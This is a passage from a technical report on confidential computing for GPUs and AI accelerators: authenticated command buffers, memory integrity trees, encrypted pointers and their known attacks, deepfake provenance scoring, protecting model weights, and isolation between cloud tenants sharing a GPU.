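Buffer 1 starts first but comes last in the table, because the GPU can check a buffer only after reaching its end.

If an attacker swaps buffers 2 and 3, the GPU jumps to what should be buffer 2 and copies region R. It computes the MAC for R with sequence number 1, but the application used sequence number 4, so the first check fails before the GPU has run any program on the data.

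If only the data in regions P and Q were swapped, the check would fail even without sequence numbers, because the MAC for P does not match the contents of Q. The sequence numbers are needed to detect reordering when commands and data move together. They also reveal an omitted buffer, if another check follows it, and a resubmitted old buffer. After the eight checks in the table, the GPU's count continues at 9, so a buffer with MACs for numbers 1 to 8 no longer passes.

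Results sent from the GPU to the host are numbered separately, so each side can count the messages it receives without tracking traffic in the other direction. The two directions should also use different keys or include the direction in the MAC. Otherwise, an attacker might send a message back to its sender, which could accept it if the number matched the one it expected.

According to one passage, a driver may compute the reference MACs. That would be safe only if the driver runs inside the TEE, because a driver outside it with the MAC key could alter data and compute a matching MAC.

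### Letting the driver change addresses

The driver sometimes has a legitimate reason to change an address, such as when another program is using the memory or when the application and the GPU are on different machines with different address spaces. Changing the address in the command buffer would invalidate the buffer's MAC.

Smith and colleagues solve this with a relocation dictionary, a table that lists the original and new address for each location that may move. Suppose the application expects the prompt at address 1000 and the driver moves it to 9000. The application has already computed the MAC with address 1000 in the copy command, so the driver leaves that command unchanged and writes 9000 next to 1000 in the dictionary. The GPU copies the prompt from 9000 but uses 1000 in its running digest, so the MAC still matches.

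The MAC on the command buffer does not cover the new address, so a hostile driver could enter any location. A wrong source address does little harm, because the VERIFY MAC command after the copy fails if the data is wrong. Changing a destination address is more dangerous, because the driver might send an unencrypted result to memory that the host can read. The GPU would need a separate rule to keep results inside protected memory. It would also have to stop the driver from adding entries for addresses that the application never marked as movable.

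### When the check comes too late

The GPU checks copied data before using it, but it checks the commands only at the end of the buffer, after executing all of them. If an attacker changes a command to copy a decrypted prompt to ordinary system memory, the final check detects the change only after the prompt has leaked.

A late check can also let the application accept a wrong answer. In the sequence above, the GPU generates a MAC for the answer at step 6 but doesn't check the command buffer until step 7. An attacker could alter the program at step 5, collect the answer with its valid MAC, and stop the GPU before step 7, so the application should wait for authenticated confirmation of the last check before it accepts the answer. That would probably be enough for work that only produces a result, because the application can discard a bad one. But commands that move secrets need access controls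 that apply while they run, because the application can't undo a leak.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design of Nvidia's H100 from experiments, driver code and patents. It describes a security processor that verifies signed commands before the GPU executes them, and copy engines that encrypt whatever they move out of protected memory. Each direction of transfer has its own key, and the initialization vectors steadily increase, which together prevent an attacker from replaying a transfer.

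Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in how the driver sends management requests to another processor on the GPU through a queue in shared memory. The driver encrypts the requests, but not the pointers that mark where to read and write next. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker on the host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or omit requests, and they recommend protecting the pointers too. The Intel design includes the sequence number in the MAC, so it should catch this kind of reordering within a chain of buffers.

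### Checking every read from memory

Neither of these Intel mechanisms checks each ordinary read from the GPU's own memory. That may be acceptable if attackers can't reach the memory. Yang and Jog, like Nvidia, assume that attackers can't tamper with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose chips sit in the same package as the GPU. But Na, Lee and colleagues point out in *Common Counters* that many GPUs have separate memory chips on the circuit board, and others share system memory with the CPU. An attacker could put a probe on the connections between the GPU and that memory.

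The usual protection gives every block of memory a version number that goes up with each write. The processor encrypts the address and version number to produce a random-looking pad, then combines the pad with the data. In this scheme, called counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker could reverse the sign of a chosen weight. The processor therefore also computes a message authentication code (MAC) over the data, the address and the version number.

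The chip can't hold all the version numbers, so most are stored in the same exposed memory as the data. An attacker could restore the old data, the old MAC and the old version number together. To prevent this, the processor builds an integrity tree. Each node protects a group of version numbers or lower nodes, and the root stays on the chip.

A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, 128-byte blocks and 128 entries per node has 625 million version numbers in 4.9 million nodes. The levels above them have about 38,000, 299 and 3 nodes, followed by the root. If none of these nodes is in a cache, the processor must read four 128-byte nodes and a MAC in addition to the 128-byte block it needs. Caches usually shorten the search, because the processor can stop at the first node it has already verified. Even so, *Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad) reports that the extra data can use more than twice as much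 bandwidth as the data itself when a program's reads are irregular.

Published designs reduce this cost considerably:

- **Arranging the extra data to suit a GPU.** Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021), in *PSSM*, store it in smaller pieces that match the way GPUs divide their memory and caches. With encryption alone, the average slowdown was 5.2 per cent, so most of the remaining cost comes from checking integrity and freshness.
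- **Sharing version numbers.** Na and colleagues found that GPU programs often write to every block in a region the same number of times. In seven realistic programs, this was true of about 60 per cent of 32-kilobyte regions. Their design keeps 15 common values on the chip and uses the tree only when none of them fits. Model weights should suit it well, since a service normally writes them once and then only reads them.
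- **Working out version numbers on the chip.** Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, designed a scheme for neural-network accelerators, which move data in a predictable order. The chip counts inputs and model updates and calculates the version of each piece of data from those counts. It stores no version numbers in exposed memory and so needs no tree.

| Design | Processor | Slowdown with earlier method | Slowdown with new method |
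|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPU | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| Na and colleagues | GPU | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Hua and colleagues | neural-network accelerator | 20–30% | under 1% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams used different programs and started from different earlier methods. Na and colleagues also assume that the memory delivers each MAC alongside its data, which removes most of the overhead of fetching MACs.

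The most specialised chip has the lowest figure. A GPU can run almost any program, and its hardware generally can't predict when the program will write to a given address. A GPU that ran only one model might be able to use Hua and colleagues' approach, but someone would have to supply the right version numbers for each program. A mistake could make the GPU reject good data or, if a number repeated, accept an old copy.

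Designers can also save bandwidth by making each MAC cover more data, but only if the processor reads data in the same pieces as it wrote them. Accelerators cut each layer of a neural network into tiles, which may overlap, and the next layer may cut the same data differently. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) criticises an earlier design with one MAC per layer because these differences can cause redundant checks and let tampering go undetected. In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the tile patterns to choose how much data each MAC covers and combine MACs at several levels, which reduced the performance overhead by more than 12 per cent.

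The choice is harder for the shared engine that Zage and colleagues propose, which serves several kinds of processor. In *Unified Memory Protection with Multi-granular MAC and Integrity Tree for Heterogeneous Processors*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar system with a CPU, a GPU and two neural-network accelerators. The CPU mostly read single 64-byte blocks, while almost two-thirds of the accelerators' requests belonged to runs of 32 kilobytes. Their design tracks these patterns and switches between four sizes for both the MACs and the tree. Programs took 14 per cent less time than with a fixed size of 64 bytes, and 21 per cent less when the design also split the tree into smaller trees.

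## How can access depend on what the data is?

The protections described so far depend on where data is, who sent it and when it last changed. None of them depends on whether the data is a film, a user's prompt or a model's weights. Content-based protection does, at least in principle. Zage and colleagues describe three designs that the term could cover:

- **Protected media.** Software marks a film or a window as confidential, and the GPU keeps it encrypted wherever other software could read it.
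- **Per-object encryption.** Each object in memory, such as one user's prompt, has its own encryption, and a program needs the right pointer to decrypt it.
- **Judging content.** Several parties record evidence about whether an image is synthetic, and an algorithm turns the evidence into a score.

Protected media and per-object encryption are access controls because they determine which software can read the data. A score is only an assessment of the data, although another program could use it to refuse access.

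Of these designs, only protected media appears in the claims. Intel doesn't seem to have filed a separate application for the content-based branch. The European application has the same abstract as the one by Zage and colleagues, and none of the claims by Smith and colleagues fits this branch.

### Protected media

A film studio wants a customer's computer to show a film without letting the customer copy it. Similarly, a company that runs its model on a rented GPU wants the provider's machine to use the weights without letting the provider copy them. In both cases, the attacker may own the hardware.

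This is also why copy protection annoys people. *The frustrations and fascination of DRM*, a column in Computerworld, complained that new graphics chips would block the computer's owner from accessing the frame buffer, the memory that holds the picture on the screen. A cloud customer with a secret model would be paying to have the computer's owner, in this case the cloud provider, shut out in the same way.

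Microsoft worked out much of the basic design in the early 2000s. In its patent application *Methods and systems for cryptographically protecting secure content in video memory*, a program puts encrypted content into the graphics card's memory. The GPU's input unit decrypts it, the GPU processes it, and the output unit encrypts the result before it leaves. Microsoft intended the design to protect films and confidential dialog boxes. In 2006, Weidong Shi and colleagues proposed a GPU that would decrypt protected textures and 3D shapes and combine them only in ways their licences allowed.

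Simpler versions reached ordinary PCs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Windows graphics interface Direct3D 11 lets a program pass encrypted video to the GPU's decoder and send the driver authenticated commands and queries. *Intel beefs up CPUs with graphics power and content protection* (Tweney, 2011) describes Intel Insider, a feature of that year's Core processors that let high-definition video go to a secured HDMI port but not over an unsecured PCI bus. Online film services could also recognise computers with the feature and deliver protected films only to them, a simple forerunner of attestation.

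Intel's current GPUs have a feature called Protected Xe Path, and the Linux driver code that Intel (2020) wrote for it shows how the GPU knows what to protect:

1. A program sets a flag when it creates a buffer. It must also set a matching flag on its context, the GPU's record of that program's state.
2. When the program first uses the buffer, the driver notes which key is current. On later uses, it checks that the key is still the same.
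3. Certain events, such as putting the computer to sleep, make the hardware discard the key. The driver then rejects any commands that use the old buffers, and the screen shows black frames in their place.

The GPU relies on the flag and never examines the data to check whether it is a film, so a program that doesn't set the flag gets no protection. For a rented AI model, it matters who controls the flag, because a hostile driver might silently ignore it.

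Two other limits make the feature unsuitable for cloud AI. The driver supports only one protected session, so it could not give each customer a separate key. According to a comment in Linux's newer Intel driver, the feature works only on GPUs integrated with the CPU, which rules out most data-centre GPUs.

### A confidential window on an untrusted desktop

Zage and colleagues extend protected media to virtual machines. Suppose a hospital employee's laptop holds patient records in a confidential virtual machine and runs a web browser in the ordinary operating system. The employee wants both windows on one screen, but the ordinary operating system controls the desktop, so the records have to pass through software that may be compromised.

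An earlier Intel patent, *Secure rendering of display surfaces* (Chhabra, Dewan and colleagues, 2015), covers a protected graphics module that sends its output securely to the display hardware. The newer design adds a way to combine protected and ordinary windows, using two keys:

1. The virtual machine and a TEE on the laptop prove their identities to each other with a certificate that both received in advance. They set up a session key, and the TEE passes a copy to the GPU.
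2. The records program draws its window in a buffer inside the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine encrypts the buffer with the session key.
4. A proxy program in the ordinary operating system receives the encrypted buffer, or its address, and forwards it to the GPU through Intel's protected audio-video path.
5. The GPU decrypts the records window and combines it with the browser window.
6. The GPU encrypts the combined picture with a different key, the display key, and stores it in a display buffer.
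7. When the picture is due to appear, the GPU decrypts it and sends it to the screen.

The ordinary operating system handles only ciphertext. The records appear in plaintext inside the virtual machine, in the GPU and on the screen.

In another version, the virtual machine has direct access to part of the GPU. The GPU then draws and encrypts the window itself and can keep the session key in one of its registers, so software never handles the key.

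The display probably has a separate key to protect the other windows. The combined picture includes the employee's browser, so if the GPU encrypted the picture with the session key, software in the virtual machine could decrypt the whole desktop. With two confidential virtual machines, each could read the other's window.

The design hides the records better than it protects the employee from deception. A compromised operating system could draw an imitation of the records window and ask for a password, and the employee would have no obvious way to tell. It could also resubmit an old encrypted window, perhaps one showing last week's dose of a drug, unless the GPU checked that it was current. If the employee's typing passes through the ordinary operating system, encrypting the display does not hide it.

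The claims closely match this use, covering confidential data "to be rendered", which in context means turned into a picture. A model's weights never become a picture, so an AI company that applied the method to them would be doing something the claims do not obviously describe.

### Encrypted GPU programs

Encrypting a buffer does not help if a malicious kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) can read it. Suppose a media player uses a kernel to resize each frame of a film. A hostile driver could replace it with one that copies each frame to ordinary memory, and the GPU would decrypt the frames for the new kernel.

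*Graphics processor with encrypted kernels* (Vembu, Janus and colleagues, 2021), an Intel patent, describes a defence against a driver that substitutes its own kernel for the approved one. A security engine connected to the GPU creates a key, encrypts the approved kernel and shares the key with the GPU. In one mode, the GPU must decrypt every kernel before running it. If the driver substitutes an unencrypted kernel, decryption turns it into random-looking instructions. Vembu, Krishnan and colleagues filed the original application in December 2016, four years before the other Intel filings.

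An AI company could use the same method to restrict its weights to its own kernels. It would also keep the kernels secret, which matters to companies that have worked hard to make them fast.

However, encryption alone leaves several gaps. The GPU may still run the random-looking instructions, which could crash it, whereas a MAC would let it reject the kernel before running it. An old kernel with a known flaw would still decrypt correctly if the key had not changed. A kernel also usually receives the addresses it should read and write as separate inputs, so a driver that can alter those addresses can make an approved kernel write secret data to the wrong place. The company would therefore need both encrypted kernels and the command checks that Smith and colleagues describe.

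### A separate encryption for each object

Per-object encryption addresses leaks between users who share a tenant key. A language model service may handle thousands of users in one program, all under one tenant key. If a bug lets one user's request read past the end of its buffer and into the next user's prompt, that key does not protect the prompt.

Zage and colleagues propose that the CPU and GPU share objects through encrypted pointers. The idea comes from a line of research called cryptographic capability computing. A capability is a pointer that also carries the right to use the object it points to. Here, the encrypted pointer has two jobs. The processor decrypts it to find the object's address, and also uses the pointer, still in encrypted form, as the tweak that decrypts the object:

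- address = D(K₁, t, P)
- data = C ⊕ F(K₂, P)

P is the encrypted pointer and C is the ciphertext stored at the address. D decrypts the pointer with the key K₁ and a tweak t, which can include the object's size, type, location, owner and permissions. The application suggests K-cipher for D. F uses the key K₂ and the pointer to generate a keystream, a string of random-looking bits. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which flips each ciphertext bit where the keystream has a 1.

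F doesn't need the address, so the processor can generate the keystream while it is still decrypting the pointer, which hides some of the delay.

Suppose the service stores one user's prompt of 32 tokens, or 128 bytes, at address 20,480, with the encrypted pointer P. Another user's prompt fills the 128 bytes just before it, starting at address 20,352, with the pointer Q.

| Attempt | Pointer used | Where the read goes | Result |
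|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised read | P | 20,480 | the prompt |
| Guessed pointer | P with some encrypted bits changed | an unpredictable address | an error if the address has no memory behind it, otherwise noise |
| Buffer overflow | Q plus 128 | probably an unpredictable address | an error or noise |

In the overflow, adding 128 changes a part of the pointer that the cipher depends on, so Q plus 128 probably does not decode to 20,480. Even if the read reached that address, the processor would generate the keystream from the wrong pointer, and the prompt would decrypt to meaningless bytes.

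Each pointer also contains a version number. If the service deletes the prompt and stores something else at 20,480, the new object gets a new version number and so a different pointer. A leftover copy of P does not decrypt the new object.

Some errors still go undetected. The pointer stores sizes only as powers of two, so a 100-byte object has a 128-byte limit, and a program can read up to 28 bytes past the object's end without invalidating the pointer. More seriously, the processor can't check whether a program is using the right object. If the service mixes up two users and fetches the wrong user's pointer, the pointer is valid and that user's prompt decrypts correctly.

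The method can keep users apart within one service, but it was not built to keep out the operating system. Zage and colleagues suggest linking the keys to page tables or contexts, so that the keys change when the processor switches between programs. On an ordinary machine, the operating system manages both page tables and contexts. Durham, Brandt and colleagues patented a version that uses a trusted runtime, a layer of software that manages other programs, in *Cryptographic computing using encrypted base addresses and used in multi-tenant environments* (2022). The customer would then have to trust the runtime.

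The GPU also has to be able to interpret the pointers. In *Cryptographic Computing With Legacy Peripheral Devices*, an Intel patent application by Trikalinou, Basak and colleagues, circuits on the host's side of the bus decrypt data for devices that can't do it themselves. The data then crosses the bus in plaintext, and a probe on the bus could record it.

### How attackers can get around encrypted pointers

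*Penetrating Shields* (2023) tested cryptographic capability computing in simulation and broke both of its layers. The attack uses speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them and discards the results if it doesn't. A wrong guess at an encrypted pointer would usually crash the program. During speculative execution, the processor discards the error too, so an attacker can try many guesses without causing a crash. The processor's cache still shows traces of whether each guess led to real memory.

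The attacker is looking for a synonym, a second encrypted pointer that happens to decode to the same address as the victim's. The synonym produces a different keystream, so the data should still look like noise. But XOR has a weakness, which a single byte is enough to show. (The values are in hexadecimal.)

1. The program stores the value 48. Its pointer gives the keystream byte 5A, so memory holds 48 ⊕ 5A = 12.
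2. The attacker reads the byte through the synonym, whose keystream byte is C3, and gets 12 ⊕ C3 = D1.
3. If the attacker already knows that the true value is 48, they can compute a mask, 48 ⊕ D1 = 99. This is the difference between the two keystreams.
4. To make the program read 59 instead, the attacker writes 59 ⊕ 99 = C0 through the synonym. Memory then holds C0 ⊕ C3 = 03, which the program decrypts as 03 ⊕ 5A = 59.

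The attacker never learns the key or either keystream. The attack in *Penetrating Shields* targeted a function pointer, the stored address of the code a program will run next, and made the program jump to code the attacker had chosen.

According to *Penetrating Shields*, a stronger data cipher would make the attack harder, because the attacker might then need the victim's exact pointer instead of any synonym. Zage and colleagues describe an XOR keystream as one option, and that version would have the same weakness. GPUs generally speculate much less than CPUs, but this may not help much when the two share pointers, because an attacker could do the guessing on the CPU.

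The keystream has another weakness, which an attacker can exploit without a synonym. It depends on the key and the pointer but not on time, so the program reuses the same keystream whenever it overwrites an object. As with a repeated IV, someone with a memory probe can then compare the old and new ciphertexts to see which bits changed. Ordinary memory encryption underneath would hide both ciphertexts, so this kind of per-object encryption works better alongside it than in place of it.

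### The cost of protecting each object

Zage and colleagues expect their method to cause little or no slowdown because it needs no extra tables, registers or memory reads, but they give no measurements. *Penetrating Shields* lists cryptographic capability computing as existing only in simulation, with overhead that grows with the number of times a program uses a pointer.

Two related designs protect pointers with a message authentication code (MAC). In *Cryptographically Enforced Memory Safety*, each pointer carries a MAC over both the object's address range and a tag that shows whether the object still exists. In *Cryptographic Least Privilege Enforcement*, the MAC ties each pointer to an address range and particular access rights. Both designs check the MAC on every access, so a forged pointer causes an error instead of returning noise that a model might use.

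*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and Stephenson, 2025) describes a protection scheme designed specifically for GPUs that does not encrypt pointers. The compiler analyses the program in advance, and a small hardware buffer helps check that each access stays within a live object.

| Design | Processor | Method | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptographically Enforced Memory Safety* | CPU, simulated | MAC | 1.3% or 9.5%, depending on the mode |
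| *Cryptographic Least Privilege Enforcement* | CPU, simulated | MAC | 2.5% to 7.4% |
| Ibn Ziad and colleagues | GPU | checks without encryption | 2.3% |
| Ibn Ziad and colleagues, hardware only | GPU | checks without encryption or recompiling | 2.2% |

The CPU figures may not apply to a GPU, where 32 lanes can each use a pointer in the same cycle. One decrypted pointer might serve all the lanes if they read neighbouring parts of one object, as they often do in matrix multiplication, but the GPU might need 32 decryptions if they read scattered objects.

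The results from *GPUArmor* are the most relevant, and they weaken the case for encrypted pointers on a GPU. Plain checks catch bugs with about 2 per cent overhead, so encryption is worth adding mainly when the attacker can also read memory directly.

Research on the encrypted versions continues. *LIPPEN* (Iravani, Peri and colleagues, 2026) encrypts the whole pointer on a CPU and reports a slowdown similar to that of Arm's pointer authentication, which is already on the market. *CHERI-Crypt* (2025) combines encryption with CHERI, an architecture in which the hardware stops programs from forging capabilities. *Penetrating Shields* rates CHERI as safe from this type of forgery, but not from ordinary speculative leaks of data. *CHERI-Crypt*'s encryption engine lowered a small 32-bit processor's top clock speed by only 6 MHz, but the design needed about 3.5 times as many logic elements.

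These designs identify an object by its address, size, version and sometimes its access rights, without examining its content. The closest Zage and colleagues come to using content is including the object's type in the tweak. *Data type based cryptographic computing* (Durham, Grewal and colleagues, 2021), an Intel patent application, is devoted to the same idea, but software still has to state the type.

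### Scoring whether an image is synthetic

The third design, the Distributed Trustworthiness Record proposed by Zage and colleagues, does depend on content. It is a shared list of claims about whether an image, video or recording is a deepfake. Each entry contains a verdict, the algorithm and evidence behind it, a date, a cryptographic proof of who submitted it, and a proof of work, which is the solution to a puzzle that takes computing time. A rating agency, which may be a neural network running on a GPU, reads all the entries and computes a score.

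Their example has four conflicting claims about one image:

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fake | A source image, and a list of ordinary edits that turn it into the disputed one |
| Genuine | A model that can generate the supposed source image |
| Fake | A model that can generate the disputed image |
| Genuine | An independent audio recording of the same event |

The evidence in the third row is weak, because anyone can train a model to reproduce a genuine photograph. Zage and colleagues use a similar case to show why detecting deepfakes is hard. They suggest giving more weight to evidence that would be difficult to synthesise, such as the audio recording. But such evidence proves less as AI gets better at generating audio and video. The rating agency therefore has to decide whether the supporting evidence is fake, which is much the same problem that the record was supposed to solve.

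The record is also open to collusion. Suppose three honest experts call a photograph genuine, and one person uses ten identities to call it fake. An agency that simply counted claims would put the photograph's chance of being genuine at 3 in 13. The proposal has several defences:

- **Limits on repeat claims.** A party that has already made a claim may have to wait or do more work before making another, and the agency can count only its latest claim. Neither rule stops someone with ten identities, because a signature shows which key signed a claim but not whether two keys belong to different people.
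- **Proof of work.** If each entry cost an hour of GPU time at $3, 100 false claims would cost $300. That is very little for a political campaign, while a volunteer fact-checker would have to pay the same price per claim.
- **Harder puzzles for parties with more AI capability.** The record would judge capability from the claims themselves. Attackers could hide theirs by leaving out their best models, while an honest laboratory that submitted a powerful model as evidence would face harder puzzles.

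An agency that relied on a few laboratories it knew to be competent would be harder to fool, so it would have much less need for an open record or proof of work.

A detector avoids the problem of collusion but provides only one assessment. Intel's detector, FakeCatcher, looks for the subtle changes that blood flow causes in the pixels of a face and uses a classifier to label the video real or fake. Its result could be one entry in the record.

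Under C2PA, a provenance standard developed by technology and media companies, a camera or editing program instead attaches a signed statement of a file's origin and edits. Software can verify the signature without analyzing the picture, and it ignores unsigned claims. However, anyone can strip the statement from a file, so its absence proves little. A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real, since someone can photograph a screen. Users have to trust the companies that issue and protect the signing keys, rather than a rating agency.

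Zage and colleagues connect their score to access control in only one example. If a voice or face presented at login seems to be a deepfake, the computer can ask for further proof of identity or block some functions. The score then controls what the person may do, but it doesn't protect any data inside the GPU.

### What model weights would need

None of these designs could control access to model weights without at least four additions.

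The first is a label that a hostile driver cannot remove. Existing media protection starts when software sets a flag, which works when the player and driver cooperate. For model weights, the company could encrypt the file before sending it and attach a signed policy that names the model, its version and the kernels allowed to use it. The GPU would refuse to load the weights without the policy, and the company would release the decryption key only after checking the GPU.

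Media protection covers video decoding and display, but protecting model weights would also require covering the units that do the arithmetic. Every kernel, cache and copy engine that handled the weights would have to respect the label. Protected Xe Path has a single session on integrated GPUs, whereas a data-centre GPU would need a separate session for each customer.

The hardest rule to add is the one for output. A film stays protected all the way to the screen, so the GPU can encrypt everything it derives from the film. An AI model's answers are also derived from its weights, but they have to leave the GPU in a form the user can read. Treating all derived data as secret would stop the service from answering anyone, while releasing all output would let a malicious kernel present the weights as an answer.

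Restricting the weights to approved kernels would block the most direct way to steal them. If that failed, limiting the size of each answer would help. At four kilobytes per answer, a thief would need 35 million answers to copy 140 gigabytes of weights, and the company could watch for unusual traffic. Neither measure stops someone from training an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, because the policy allows those out.

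Finally, the company would need a way to withdraw permission. When a customer's licence expires or a version turns out to be unsafe, the GPU should stop accepting the old policy, even if someone has kept a valid copy. Deleting the key works only if no other copy of the key exists. Otherwise, the GPU needs a protected counter or clock to detect an outdated policy.

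## How can several customers share one processor safely?

A small model may keep only part of a GPU busy, so cloud companies often put several customers on one chip. Sharing the chip means deciding which engines, how much memory and how much time each customer gets. These decisions affect security as well as efficiency, and a bad one can undo the protections described so far. If company B receives a block of memory that still holds company A's prompts, it may be able to read them without breaking a cipher. If both companies use one cache at the same time, company B can time its own reads and learn something about company A's work. A customer who takes over every engine can stop everyone else's service.

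In the resource-management part of the Intel filings, Smith and colleagues describe circuits that block a new customer until the previous one has left, software that allocates shares of the hardware, and a way to split one model between the CPU and GPU. The application's published claims cover only the model splitting.

### Ways to divide a GPU

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already offer several ways to share:

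| Method | How customers share | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | They take turns on the whole GPU | Engines and caches, one customer after another |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Their programs run at the same time | Caches, memory bandwidth and the effects of some crashes |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Each gets fixed engines, cache and memory | The bus to the host, the power supply and some address-translation hardware |

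MIG separates customers most strictly. According to Nvidia's *MIG User Guide*, MIG divides a GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own path through the cache banks and memory controllers. One customer's heavy traffic therefore shouldn't slow another's.

The smallest MIG instance on an 80-gigabyte H100 has about 10 gigabytes of memory. The 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example would need whole GPUs, so MIG is mainly useful to customers with small models. MIG also doesn't protect customers from the cloud provider, whose administrators create and remove the instances through the driver.

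### What the last customer left behind

Each GPU core has a small, fast scratchpad called local memory, where a program keeps values it will soon need again. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs, so another user's ordinary program could read what remained. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked when a language model with seven billion weights answered a single question, which was enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw no such leak on the Nvidia, Intel and Arm GPUs they tested.

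Like the registers, local memory holds plaintext, so the GPU has to overwrite it before another customer's program starts. Several GPU makers released fixes, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears leftover values and stops different users' programs from running in parallel.

Smith and colleagues propose to control the changeover with a hardware latch, a circuit that records which customer occupies a set of resources and blocks access by anyone else. Suppose company B is waiting for engines that company A has been using:

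1. The orchestrator, the provider's software for placing jobs on machines, reads company B's service agreement to find out what the job needs. It then asks a scheduling service what is free.
2. Intel's Resource Director Technology, which allocates hardware across the whole machine, assigns company B a latch. It gathers the GPU engines, CPU cores, memory and storage for the job, and the latch shows that the allocation is pending.
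3. Once everything is in place, the latch changes to "allocated".
4. The machine attests to its hardware, loads company B's code and data, and attests again.
5. The job runs and returns its results.
6. The machine releases the resources, checks that each has returned to the unallocated state, and makes the latch available to the next customer.

Smith and colleagues want customers to "leave no trace", but the check in step 6 only tests whether the resources are still assigned to someone. A core can be unassigned and still contain company A's data, which is how LeftoverLocals arose. To work as intended, the latch would have to stay closed until the hardware confirmed that it had cleared the registers, local memory and caches.

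Clearing all of a GPU's memory between customers adds little delay overall if customers change rarely. At 3 terabytes per second, a GPU needs about 27 milliseconds to write zeros over 80 gigabytes of memory, which is too long for one that switches customers every few milliseconds. Such a GPU could clear only the small memories inside the chip and leave each customer's data in main memory, encrypted under a separate key. When a customer left for good, the GPU would destroy that customer's key, making any leftover ciphertext unreadable.

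The latches also help with availability. Without a fixed order for acquiring them, company A might hold the GPU engines while it waits for CPU cores, and company B might hold those cores while it waits for the engines. Neither job would ever start. Smith and colleagues prevent such deadlocks by arranging the latches in a hierarchy.

### Leaks between neighbours

Clearing memory does not prevent leaks between customers who use the processor at the same time. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhenkai Zhang, Tyler Allen and colleagues found that MIG instances on the Nvidia GPUs they studied still shared the last level of the translation lookaside buffer, which stores recent address translations. When one instance fills this buffer, another instance's memory accesses slow down. One program can use these delays to send data to another, with a slow access for 1 and a fast one for 0.

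This is a covert channel, which needs a cooperating program on each side. The sender might be a malicious software library that company A installed without knowing what it does. Even if company A has blocked its network access, the library can still signal to a program in the neighbouring instance.

The team reached about 30 kilobits per second on a commercial cloud. At that rate, a four-kilobyte prompt would leak in about a second, while 140 gigabytes of weights would take around 14 months.

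Links between GPUs can carry much more. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues studied an Nvidia server whose GPUs could reach one another's memory over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. A program on one GPU could crowd another GPU's cache, creating a covert channel that carried about 4 megabytes per second. At that speed, transferring 140 gigabytes would take less than ten hours.

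They also demonstrated a side channel, which works without help from the victim. By monitoring the cache, a program could identify which application was running on the other GPU and estimate the size of a neural network's hidden layer. The layer size reveals something about the model's design, but far less than a copy of the weights would.

Encryption can't stop these leaks, because the attacker learns from timing and doesn't need to read the victim's data. Hardware makers can divide more components between customers, and providers can switch off links between GPUs that belong to different customers. For a secret model, the simplest remedy is not to share a GPU, although that gives up the savings from sharing.

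### Who hands out the slices?

Smith and colleagues call each customer's share of the hardware a slice, which may consist of dedicated engines or turns on shared ones. Each new slice generates its own public and private key pair. The GPU's resource manager registers the public key with the orchestrator. The orchestrator then uses that key to encrypt the customer's code, data and other keys, so only the slice should be able to decrypt them.

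When a job also needs other processors, several resource managers have to coordinate. The application proposes doing this through an election, in which one tenant's slice becomes manager for the others. The winner may be the slice with the lightest load, the first one available, or the next in turn. None of these criteria depends on whether the slice is trustworthy.

Suppose company A's slice wins and company B needs space on another processor:

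1. Company A's slice asks for attestation of that processor and judges whether it is safe for company B.
2. It requests a slice there. The processor's own resource manager creates the slice, generates a pair of migration keys and puts them in the slice's memory.
3. Company A's slice passes the public migration key to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator encrypts company B's code and data with that key and sends them back through company A's slice.
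5. Company B's slice decrypts them and runs the job. When it finishes, the system deletes everything except the results.

The arrangement is meant to make allocation predictable and avoid deadlock. It also gives company A considerable power over a company that may be its competitor:

| Company A's task | What it could do if hostile | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the attestation | Approve a compromised processor | Company B checks the evidence itself |
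| Pass on the public key | Substitute its own key and read company B's data | The processor signs the key and the orchestrator verifies the signature |
| Carry the encrypted job | Delay or discard it | Another route to the slice |
| Create a key for messages within the group | Read the whole group's messages | A separate key for each pair of slices |

The substituted key is the most serious problem. The hardware could probably supply a suitable signature, since the migration keys come from a seed tied to the processor's root of trust. But Smith and colleagues don't include the orchestrator's check in their steps. They also don't say whether company A can alter the management code in its slice. If the maker has signed that code and company A can't change it, most of the entries in the table are no longer a concern.

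Customers must therefore trust the resource manager, the other processor's manager and the orchestrator. The other processor's manager generates the private migration key, so it could keep a copy. The orchestrator has company B's code and data in plaintext before it encrypts them. The customer could remove the orchestrator from the trusted computing base by checking that the public key came from the right hardware and then encrypting its own job. The orchestrator could still refuse to run the job but couldn't read it.

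### Splitting a model between CPU and GPU

Smith and colleagues also use "slice" for part of a neural network. They suggest giving the GPU the linear layers, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and the CPU the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between them. They expect this to be faster, which is unlikely on a modern GPU because moving the values to the CPU and back usually takes longer than applying the function on the GPU. They also suggest splitting the network for secrecy, with confidential layers on the CPU and the rest on the GPU, so that no single tenant sees the whole model.

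A network small enough to compute by hand shows how this works. It takes two numbers, and only its middle layer is confidential:

- **Layer 1, on the GPU:** turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b).
- **Layer 2, on the CPU, confidential:** turns (a, b) into (2a − b, a + 3b).
- **Layer 3, on the GPU:** adds the first number to half of the second.

For the input (3, 1), the computation goes like this:

1. The resource manager creates a shared key and gives it to the GPU engines and the CPU cores. They use it to attest to each other.
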